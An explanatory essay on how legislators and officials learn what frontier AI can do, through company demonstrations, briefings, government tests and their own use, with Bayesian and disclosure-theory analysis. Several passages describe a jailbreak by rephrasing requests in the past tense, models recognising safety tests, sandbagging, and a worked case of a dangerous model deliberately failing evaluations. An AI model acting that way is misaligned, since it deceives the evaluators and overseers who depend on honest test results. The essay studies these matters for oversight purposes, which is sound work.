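# How Policymakers and the Public Learn What Frontier AI Can Do: Private Demonstrations, Briefings and Government Access

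## How officials come to see frontier AI

On 13 May 2026, Anthropic executives privately showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview finds and reasons through software flaws. Anthropic had announced the model in April but held it back from full release on national-security grounds, so the public could not use it. A committee aide quoted in GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) described the session as one of the first live demonstrations given to Congress.

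Legislators, ministers and civil servants learn what the most advanced AI systems can do by watching private demonstrations, attending briefings, reading the results of government tests and trying the products themselves. They often learn this before the public does, and then have to decide whether to regulate, buy or restrict systems that few people outside the developer have examined.

Officials depend on private demonstrations, briefings and government access because developers know more about frontier AI than they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, notes that companies know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders mostly don't. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.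 Economists call this kind of gap an information asymmetry. A private demonstration narrows it, but the developer decides by how much. The problem is made worse by the pace of development, since the best systems improve from month to month while a major law usually takes years. If officials act early, they risk making bad rules on thin evidence, but if they wait for better evidence, harm may occur in the meantime.

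Most of the documented cases come from the United States and Britain. Officials in Paris, Delhi or Beijing may learn about AI quite differently.

### The terms officials meet

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. It notes that the boundary moves with the technology and with the tools and permissions people give a system. Examples of frontier models therefore date quickly. When a researcher from CSET, a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, explained frontier AI to a House subcommittee, the current examples included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, but by September 2026 OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra.

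Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Keeping Mythos from the public is an access rule, while a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb is usually the effect of training. Neither kind is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A jailbroken model is one whose safeguards someone has bypassed or removed. It can behave very differently from the version on sale, so anyone watching a demonstration needs to know whether the safeguards were on.

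In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release. In the United States that body may be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and in Britain the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A test gives officials more systematic evidence than a demonstration does, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

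Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the difficult term to define. Loosely, it means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. That leaves a lot of room for interpretation, as two published definitions show.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each, and checks this with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. An evaluator applying the charter would look at whether the system does jobs in workplaces better than a person, with nobody directing each step, while one applying the paper would look at a profile of scores across reading, speed, memory and other abilities.

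A system that does most office work well and unsupervised, but stores almost nothing in long-term memory, could meet the charter's definition of AGI and fail the paper's. A system that scored well on every test, but needed a person to set up and check each piece of work, would meet the paper's definition but not the charter's. Two officials using different definitions could agree on everything they saw either system do and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

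Aguilera Briones (2026) makes the same point more formally. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and it could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so this is only a worked illustration. But definitions of AGI do vary. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that measures AI capabilities, also lists definitions based on $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP.

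When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing "Welcome to the AGI era". Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the launch materials made no formal claim either way. An official briefed by OpenAI that week could have come away believing that AGI had arrived or that the term was poorly defined.

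Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is defined as a stage beyond AGI, but people blur the two in conversation. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas as saying that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Musser explains that generality and level of ability are separate: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

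Members of Congress have used both "AGI" and "superintelligence" on the record. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that at a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced an "AGI Safety Act" that would require AGI to be aligned with human values, and Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. A law like Krishnamoorthi's would start to apply when machines outperform people at most paid work if it used the charter's definition of AGI. If it used the paper's definition, it would start to apply when they pass the tests, which might be years earlier or later. Surveys that ask officials when they expect AGI have the same problem, since the answer depends on the definition.

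### The channels

How far an outsider can trust what comes through a channel depends on who picks the material, who is in the room, and whether anyone else can check it afterwards. The table gives the usual arrangement for each channel, though individual sessions vary.

| Channel | Who chooses what is shown | Who attends | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company demonstration | The developer picks the model, the task and the settings | Invited members and staff | Usually only what attendees tell reporters |
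| Company briefing | The developer, though officials can press with questions | Members or staff, sometimes only those with security clearance | Often just the fact of the meeting |
| Outside researcher's demonstration | The researcher, using models within reach | Invited members and staff | Attendees' remarks, plus any research the presenters publish |
| Campaign briefing | The campaigner or scientist | Officials who accept the meeting | Whatever the campaign or the official discloses |
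| Government test | The testing body, within the access the developer grants | Technical staff, who report to officials | A published report, a summary or nothing, as the government decides |
| Intelligence briefing | The agency | A few cleared legislators or ministers | At most the fact of the briefing |
| Official's own use | The official, from the products on offer | The official, perhaps with staff | Normally none |

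Companies dominate the first two rows, and they usually have more than one interest in dealing with the government. When Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark met members of the Homeland Security Committee in March 2026, the company was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the dispute came up only briefly. There is no sign that it distorted the briefing.

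Some briefings on frontier AI are more secret than others. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed congressional staff in separate classified sessions, according to an Axios report relayed in Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). The public learns even less about intelligence briefings. Senator Mark Warner told Politico that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency, had briefed him and Senator Tom Cotton on Mythos, but gave no details.

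Demonstrations by outside researchers can be easier to verify than those by developers. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) mentions a closed demonstration of jailbroken AI by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security. In press coverage posted by the committee, Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf". That makes such a demonstration more useful as evidence, because other researchers can get the same tools and check whether they behave as the presenters said. Only the developer and its chosen partners can do this with an unreleased model.

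Invitation lists also overstate how many officials learn about a model firsthand. Several senior members missed the May demonstration of Mythos, including the committee's top Democrat and the chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee, and the office of another said she would get a rundown from staff, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. A member who relies on staff in this way hears a summary of what the presenters chose to show.

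When governments test AI, the developer no longer chooses the tasks, but the public may still learn nothing from the tests. In June 2026 President Trump ordered three departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of advanced AI, along with a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models. Ogles described the order two days later at a public hearing, and Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. In contrast to everything in the table, the hearing had witnesses from Google, an industry body, a security start-up and a civil-liberties group, and anyone can read what they said and object to it.

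In June 2025, Transformer reported on documents showing that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A list of meetings identifies who attended, but not what, if anything, the visitors showed Kyle.

Officials learn what AI can do most independently by using it themselves, in the sense that nobody else writes the prompts. But they can try only the products a company has chosen to offer, with the safeguards on.

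### From capability to action

The claim that demonstrations inform policy combines four steps: a system has some capability, someone shows officials part of it, the officials come to believe something, and they then act or don't. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others don't.

What a model can do depends on the tools it has, whether its safeguards are on, and how much work testers put into drawing out its best performance (known as elicitation). Officials see the model under only some of these conditions. After one closed session, the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said that Anthropic had told Mythos to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money, and that it did (The News International, *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model*, 2026). If his account is accurate, the model succeeded at least once in that system, but measuring its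 success rate would take repeated trials.

Officials can also see AI in war games. In July 2026, members of the Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China took part in a closed exercise, set in 2027, in which an AI agent simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American ports, railways and utilities. This can teach members a good deal about their own decisions, but it doesn't measure what any model can do to a real port.

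Officials' beliefs are hard to determine even when they speak on the record. In its release about the war game, the House Homeland Security Committee quotes Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members taking part, as saying that China "is no longer months behind us in AI development". The same release reprints a news report in which he puts the gap at three to five months. He probably meant much the same thing both times, that the American lead is short, but anyone coding his beliefs from the text would get two different answers. A demonstration of an American model could not have shown him either figure, so he must have got them from a briefing or some other source.

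Alarm doesn't necessarily lead officials to act, or determine which policy they favor. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the June 2025 hearing had "scared the hell out of" many of the members present, but in the same week, according to Transformer, Congress seemed poised to bar states from regulating AI for a decade. After the May demonstration of Mythos, the committee's aide said it was urgent to get such models to federal agencies so that they could find and patch flaws before adversaries exploited them. After the jailbroken-model demonstration, Representative August Pfluger called for guardrails. Trump's order came less than three weeks after the Mythos session, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the session led to the order.

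Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. Government tests measure capability under the conditions the testers were able to set up. Theory can predict what a presenter who knows more than the audience and gains from a particular decision would reveal or leave out, as long as its assumptions hold. Case reports, most of them journalism, establish that a session took place and what people said afterwards. Campaigners' records of their own outreach add counts of meetings and of later support, though campaigners have an interest in high counts. Surveys record officials' beliefs at one moment, usually without showing where those beliefs came from. Experiments can trace a change of mind to a particular message because they assign messages at random, but the setting is much more controlled than a committee room. Policy histories trace an action back to the briefings that preceded it, but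 rarely establish whether the same policy would have been adopted anyway. Polls measure the views of the public, most of whom have never attended a demonstration or briefing, so they bear on officials' actions only as far as officials respond to voters.

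## What a demonstration can and cannot prove

If Claude Mythos Preview did withdraw money from a banking system, as the House committee's chairman said, that one success shows that an AI model can do so, however many attempts failed before it. It doesn't show that the model can do it reliably, or that it would have succeeded against a bank with better defences.

For some decisions, it is enough to know that something is possible. A bank regulator who had thought such a theft impossible now has a reason to look at the defences. But an agency considering letting the model guard the agency's network needs the model to work almost every time, and one success can't establish that.

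### The tries behind a success

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of its attempts. If the presenters run it 50 times before the visitors arrive and save a recording of any run that works, the chance that they will have at least one success to show is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The recording would be genuine, and nobody would have to lie about it.

An official who watches the recording can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change her mind. For each explanation of what she has seen, she multiplies how likely she thought it was beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if it were true. She then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get her new belief in that explanation. Say she starts with a 30% belief that the model is reliable, meaning it succeeds 90% of the time, and a 70% belief that it is unreliable and succeeds 5% of the time.

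If the presenters ran the model once and it worked, the products for "reliable" and "unreliable" are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Her belief that the model is reliable rises to 0.27 / 0.305, or 88.5%. If they instead ran it 50 times and showed her one success, a reliable model would almost certainly have produced one, but an unreliable model would also have had a 92% chance of doing so. The products are then 0.3 and about 0.65, so seeing the same success raises her belief only to about 32%.

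A success is stronger evidence when fewer tries were hidden. If it was the best of 5 tries, her estimate should be about 65%, and if it was the best of 20, about 40%. Usually she won't know how many tries there were. If she thinks it equally likely that she saw a single attempt or the best of 50, her estimate should be about 46%.

She can easily correct for this by asking the presenters to run it again. If she sees a new success, her belief rises from 32% to about 89%, and if she sees a new failure, it falls to about 5%. These figures hold only if there are just two kinds of model and each attempt is independent of the last. Real models have success rates all along the range, so the exact numbers will differ, but a success that the presenters picked will still be much weaker evidence than one they didn't.

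Running the same task again doesn't help if the presenters picked the task. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading models as "jagged". In the evidence they reviewed, which ran to late 2025, systems that could answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A company could try 50 tasks, pick the one its model does perfectly, and demonstrate it repeatedly. The official would have to choose the task to find out about the other 49.

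Even a model that usually fails can be dangerous if misused. A criminal who can run a model with a 5% success rate 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, and may need only one. This reasoning applies when attempts take little time or money, failures go unnoticed and a success is easy to recognise. It doesn't apply to an intruder whose first failed attempt sets off an alarm, or to someone whose every attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. So a recording that should have little influence on a buyer may still matter a great deal to a security official, provided that the presenters tell her how many tries it took.

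A demonstration also rarely includes a comparison. An official who watches a chatbot explain the steps towards making a poison can't see how far the user would have got with a search engine. That comparison would show the uplift, which is the improvement in someone's performance that comes from using AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already tolerates from earlier technologies. To measure it, researchers need to compare people using the model with a group doing the same task without it.

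### When the model fails

A model may fail because it can't do the task or because the testers didn't get it to. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, which includes choosing the wording of the instructions, the tools the model has, the time it gets and the number of attempts.

The same kind of calculation shows how much the quality of elicitation matters. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out some attack. If the elicitation is good enough that a capable model would succeed 90% of the time, and an incapable one never would, a single failure lowers her estimate to about 4%. With weak elicitation, where a capable model would succeed only 20% of the time, a failure lowers it only to about 26%. Ten weak attempts would be roughly as informative as one good one if they were independent, but they seldom are, because a badly worded instruction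 will spoil all ten in the same way.

Testers are not yet good at drawing out what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues write that evaluations are constrained by a limited set of techniques for doing so, and that there is no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. Some of the most important abilities are also awkward to test. Bengio and colleagues point out that checking for them might mean prompting a model to do part of the work of making a weapon. They also report experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. If a model refuses a dangerous request during a demonstration, the official learns something about how its safeguards handle that wording, but very little about what a jailbroken copy could do.

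Officials should treat a reassuring demonstration with at least as much suspicion as an alarming one, because a success that somebody checks is harder to fake than a failure, which a presenter can produce by not trying very hard.

### What officials can read into silence

Companies may show what suits them and keep quiet about the rest. Some economists have argued that this shouldn't work, because buyers assume that anything a seller leaves out is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made the argument in a 1981 paper on warranties, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, applied it to salesmen. Milgrom (2008), *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives an example close to an AI company's private demonstration, in which a firm courts investors with an impressive demonstration of its new technology.

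In a simple example of this argument, a company has tested its model and knows its safety grade, from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe). Officials consider each grade equally likely. The company can publish the grade or say nothing, but it can't forge one, and it wants officials to think the model is safe. If officials took silence to mean an average grade of 3, a company with a 4 or 5 would publish. Silence would then imply a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a company with a 3 would publish too. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a company with a 2 would also publish. Only a company with a 1 would have no reason to publish, so officials could infer its grade from its silence and would learn the grade in every case without a law requiring disclosure.

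The argument breaks down when officials don't know what evidence the company holds. Suppose officials in the example think there is an even chance that the company never ran the test. A silent company may now simply have no result to show, so a company with a grade of 1 or 2 can stay quiet, and officials who reason correctly will treat it as though it had a grade of about 2.6. If officials were 90% sure that the company had run the test, they would treat a silent company as about a 1.7, and only a company with a 1 would stay quiet. In this model, a public register of which tests a company has run, without any results, would by itself lead companies to disclose some results.

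Companies may also stay silent for innocent reasons that have nothing to do with danger. Bengio and colleagues list protecting intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the model among them. A company that has found a serious flaw in widely used software would be reckless to describe it in public before someone has fixed it.

The argument also requires officials to know which way the company wants to push them, which is harder with AI because a developer might gain from either alarm or reassurance. Alarm can help it sell defensive tools or win support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, while reassurance can help it avoid rules altogether. Suppose officials in the example think the two motives are equally likely. A company that wants to reassure hides a 1 or a 2, and one that wants to alarm hides a 4 or a 5, so the hidden scores average 3. Officials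 then learn nothing from the company's silence, even if they are certain that it ran the test.

Tobacco is the standard case of the argument failing in practice. Bommasani and colleagues recount how cigarette companies confirmed the harm from smoking in their own research while, from 1954, paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They describe a similar pattern at ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. People outside the companies didn't know this research existed, so they couldn't infer anything from the failure to disclose it. The companies also made misleading statements, which the theory assumes they won't do. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies. They conclude that transparency needs independent checking, because a company can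 distort the evidence even after some of it is public.

### Choosing the test

A company could report every result honestly and still influence an official's decision by choosing which test to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out the limits of this influence in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The same calculation applies to a sender who wants an official to restrict an AI model.

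The official believes there is a 0.3 probability that the model is dangerous, and she will act if that reaches 0.5. Without a test, she does nothing. With a perfect test, she acts 30% of the time, whenever the model is dangerous. The sender, who wants her to act, can get her to do so more often with a less accurate test that flags every dangerous model and three in seven safe ones. Out of 100 models, this test flags all 30 dangerous ones and 30 of the 70 safe ones. Half of the flagged models are dangerous, so a flag raises her belief to exactly 0.5, and she acts 60% of the time.

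She isn't fooled at any point. She knows how the test works and why the sender chose it. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs after the test average out to the belief she started with, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The sender can't change the average, but can choose how to spread it. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model has her do what the sender wants. If 29 safe models set off the alarm instead of 30, she would have a positive reason to act, and the sender would lose only one percentage point.)

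However, the test is worthless to her if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. She would be right about 70 models in 100 if she left them all alone, and she is right about the same number with the sender's test, correctly leaving 40 alone and correctly acting on 30.

A sender who wants to reassure the official does the same thing in reverse. If the official starts with a 0.7 probability that the model is dangerous and would act by default, the sender's best test passes every safe model and three in seven dangerous ones, so that she holds back 60% of the time. If she starts at 0.3, she already holds back by default, so the sender does best by not testing at all. In practice, a test designed to alarm might give the model generous tools, no safeguards and a poorly defended target, while one designed to reassure might be short, with the safeguards on and little elicitation.

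The result depends on honest reporting. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with settings such as drug trials, where companies must submit the design to the regulator before they collect any data. They also show that the sender can withhold results without changing the outcome if the receiver can verify whatever the sender reveals and knows which test the sender ran. A private demonstration often fails the last condition because the official sees the run but not the rehearsals.

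Selective reporting doesn't help the sender against a receiver who reasons correctly, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication gains the sender more than choosing the test and reporting the result honestly. With these numbers, the most the sender can achieve is 60%. But an official who takes results at face value, and so treats the best of 50 tries as a single try, will end up 88.5% sure that the model is reliable when the evidence supports 32%.

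The ceiling also depends on both sides starting with the same belief, which is doubtful for AI. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that some experts believed societal-scale harm could arise within months, while others thought such risks were decades away. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* analyses the case where sender and receiver disagree from the start.

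### Helping legislators who already agree

The discussion so far has treated a demonstration as an attempt to change someone's mind. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed a different account of what lobbyists do. They wanted to explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to persuade them or buy their votes.

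Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about many issues but have time and staff for only a few. A lobbyist gives a friendly legislator policy analysis, political intelligence and labour such as drafting. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because the legislator still has to put in effort, but each hour she spends on the lobbyist's issue produces more. She gets more done on the issue and may choose to spend more time on it, though her opinions, and possibly her vote, stay the same. For example, if someone hands a member a draft amendment and a list of witnesses, her staff might achieve in ten hours a week on AI what would otherwise have taken twenty.

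This kind of help seems especially valuable for AI, because technical knowledge is scarce in government. Bengio and colleagues note that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research at all. A live demonstration gives a sympathetic member a vivid story to tell colleagues and an expert to call afterwards.

The persuasion account predicts that presenters will seek out undecided officials and that those officials' beliefs will change. The subsidy account predicts that presenters will seek out allies, and that the effect will show up in bills, amendments and hearings while the allies' beliefs stay the same. A survey taken before and after a demonstration could therefore find no change of opinion even if the demonstration affected what officials did. Counting the supporters who came to a briefing could overstate how many people it persuaded, since many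 of them may have been supporters already. Presenters could easily be persuading some officials and helping others, and an official who only half agrees may need both.

In Hall and Deardorff's subsidy account, groups with more analysts can subsidise more effort, so causes with rich backers advance faster than others even when legislators are neither corrupt nor deceived. A legislator who depends on a developer for her technical knowledge will also tend to see the subject through the developer's material, even if every statement in it is accurate.

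### Missing disclosure and missing science

Officials lack two kinds of evidence about frontier AI, and each needs a different remedy. The first is information that a company has and could disclose, such as how many attempts lay behind a demonstration, what data it used to train the model and which internal tests the model failed. The second is information that even the company doesn't have, such as how the model will behave next year when used by people nobody thought to study.

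Bengio and colleagues draw the same line. They put gaps in scientific understanding and information asymmetries in separate categories, and observe that the second would remain even if researchers solved the first. (They have two more categories, market failures and problems of institutional design.)

The science of AI still has large gaps. Developers train a model towards a measurable target, such as predicting the next word, which only partly matches what they want the model to do. They often can't trace how the model's billions of internal numbers turned an input into an output. Engineers in older safety-critical industries can often show that a system meets a measured standard of reliability, but nobody can yet show to a similar standard that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

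Test results are also a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They cite a study that adjusted models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so an official could have seen every score without learning of the problem.

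Secrecy also slows the science. Researchers have found that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring some dangerous knowledge, but outsiders can't study this in a commercial model without knowing what data went into it. They also can't build their own copy, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Models whose developers publish the trained parameters ease these problems somewhat.

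The distinction helps with the choice between acting early and waiting for better evidence. The California report, quoting an earlier edition of the international one, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues respond to the dilemma mainly with policies that would generate evidence, such as required disclosure, access for outside evaluators, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Officials can adopt these before they know how large the risk is. Disclosure can fill the first kind of gap fairly quickly, but for the second it only gives researchers material to work with.

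Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. This is fair, although it is easier to apply to a bomb whose physics is understood than to a model whose workings aren't. Their main historical warnings come from tobacco, fossil fuels and the insecure design of the early internet, where people who raised the alarm turned out to be right. Those cases clearly illustrate the harm that waiting can do, but they are little help in judging how often early alarms are false, which also matters when deciding whether to act early.

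### When systems outrun their overseers

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing technology, from software that predicts reoffending for American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies. Rost argues that overseers face a different kind of opacity as systems become more capable, and that disclosure stops working with frontier models. The court software is a trade secret, so a court order to disclose it would solve most of the problem. A frontier model, however, may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, in which case even an evaluator with full access to its internals and training records can't tell what it will do in use. Under voluntary commitments, the company also writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result, so there is no outside party to disclose to.

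The theory behind this comes from an earlier paper, Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). The paper argues that ideas about legitimate government assume the governors and the governed have roughly similar minds, so that each can follow the other's reasons. Its main case is an imagined superintelligence with authority over people, which is very different from a committee watching a product demonstration.

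The comparison of six cases is thin evidence, as Rost acknowledges. One person did all the rating. The most capable systems also had the weakest institutions, so the sample can't show which caused the trouble. The US Food and Drug Administration, which has legal powers and long experience, showed less strain over its AI medical devices than the courts did over much simpler software. The paper is also inconsistent about where disclosure stops working. Its discussion places that point at systems that adapt to oversight or companies that oversee themselves, but its summary table marks disclosure as insufficient for a case that involves neither: the lack of any AI equivalent to counting centrifuges in a nuclear inspection.

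Even on its own terms, the argument doesn't support the broad claim that disclosure fails once systems become more capable than their overseers. In Rost's account, the effectiveness of disclosure depends on whether the system or its developer can respond strategically to oversight. A program that predicts how proteins fold may far exceed any human at its task and, on Rost's hypothesis, still be governable through disclosure. Companies testing their own models is an institutional problem, and a government with the power to run its own tests could change that without being smarter than the model.

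Overseers can also check many things that they couldn't do themselves. A programmer who would never have found a software flaw can often confirm it once somebody points it out. Most of what an official needs to know about a demonstration can be checked in the same way, such as how many times the presenters ran the model, who picked the task, whether the safeguards were on, and whether a person stepped in. A company can answer these questions about a model of any ability, and an auditor with access to the logs can verify the answers.

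The objection is strongest where someone claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80%. A model that recognises a test may not deliberately fail it, and Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour seen in experiments may not carry over to real use. In the worst case, though, a dangerous model that could pass a good test 90% of the time would deliberately fail whenever it recognised one. If it recognised 80% of tests, it would pass only 18%. An official who initially saw a 30% chance that the model was dangerous would still put the chance at about 26% after watching it fail, the same as with weak elicitation, and publishing the result in full wouldn't lower that figure. Testers would have to find conditions that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or read its intentions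 from its internal workings, and methods for the latter are still unreliable.

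## Demonstrations and briefings by AI companies

Press accounts of company demonstrations rarely include details an auditor would ask for, such as how many times the presenters ran the model or whether its safeguards were on. They do establish who met whom, roughly what the visitors saw, and what some of them said afterwards.

### OpenAI in Washington, 2021–2025

In 2021, well before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, the company sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show lawmakers DALL-E, a program that makes images from written descriptions, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, previewed GPT-4 at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress, about two months before its public release. He told them it had better security features, a claim they could not check at the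 event.

Altman's best-documented demonstration came on 15 May 2023, at a dinner in the Capitol for about 60 House members. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican, hosted the dinner. With ChatGPT on a big screen, Altman asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, and then a speech for Johnson to introduce the bill. Lieu told the Times that the answers were convincing and drew chuckles. Johnson told CNBC (2023) that the demonstrations were "fascinating" and that he thought they had amazed a lot of members. An unnamed person in the room told CNN (2023) that the members were "riveted" and that most of them acknowledged the need to regulate AI.

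ChatGPT had been public for months, so the members could have tried the same thing at home. Altman gave them two hours of his time but no special access. Post office bills are short and follow a fixed pattern, which makes them about the easiest legislation for a chatbot to draft. The demonstration showed that ChatGPT could produce convincing formulaic text on request. It didn't show whether AI should be regulated, and many of the members may already have favoured regulation. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023) reported that Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker of the House, had already taken members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course.

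Altman seems to have told different audiences different things about jobs. In March he warned Lieu that AI could have a devastating effect on labour and cut the working week from five days to one. Representative Ro Khanna told CNN that at the dinner Altman said AI "can help with tasks, not jobs", and praised him for "ramping down the hype". The next day Altman told a Senate hearing that AI may "entirely automate away some jobs", according to CNN's wire report, carried by KTVZ. These remarks are consistent if Khanna was describing the chatbots of 2023 and the others concerned later systems. But a member who went only to the dinner would have heard the most reassuring version, and nothing shown on the screen gave any reason to believe it over the others.

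By June 2023 Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress. He had also toured 17 cities abroad and met the leaders of France, Britain and the European Commission. In January 2024 he met privately with Johnson, who by then was Speaker. Altman and Johnson's office both said the two men had discussed the risks of AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, US House Speaker Mike Johnson discuss AI's risk* (2024).

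That summer OpenAI reportedly went further and showed national security officials a technique the public couldn't use. According to The Information, Altman's team demonstrated Strawberry, which was meant to help models with multi-step tasks such as mathematics problems. The claim is weakly supported, since it came from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the meetings. If it is right, the officials saw Strawberry working while the public knew about it only from leaks. Nobody has described what the officials thought of it.

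On 19 January 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) reported that Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for US officials on 30 January. The article also made a much larger claim, that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would soon announce a breakthrough leading to "Ph.D.-level super-agents". Its sources were unnamed people in government and the leading companies. It warned that AI investors have reason to hype small advances, and quoted an OpenAI researcher complaining about "vague AI hype". Fortune (2025) called the article "rather breathless".

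Axios' *Altman gives AI show-and-tell to D.C. power players* (2025) confirmed that OpenAI gave an off-the-record demonstration near Capitol Hill. Kyrylenko's *The AI Deep State?* (2025), published in the conservative magazine The New American, relays Axios' account. OpenAI showed an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that it planned to release within about two months. According to The New American, the audience included Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Senator Mike Rounds and the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan. Altman also estimated how much the technology would be worth to the American economy, which a demonstration could not confirm.

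Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, also attended the preview. He wrote in his newsletter that it was "wholly unimpressive" and that other laboratories seemed to have demonstrated the technology already. This is one economist's opinion, but readers of the advance coverage were probably expecting more than he saw.

### Mythos in the spring of 2026

Anthropic told the government about Claude Mythos Preview before it told the public. It briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities, for attack and defence, according to an unnamed company official quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. Those briefed included staff of CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The company official didn't say whether anyone saw the model running.

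Anthropic had a large financial stake in its relations with the government when it briefed officials on Mythos. It was suing to overturn the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. In March it had won a court order blocking a ban on government use of its technology, after arguing that the ban could cost it billions of dollars. The briefings therefore also reminded officials of what they would lose by excluding the company.

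That is a reason to check what Anthropic told them. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were soon testing Mythos on their own systems, so officials could ask the banks, rather than Anthropic, whether it found real flaws.

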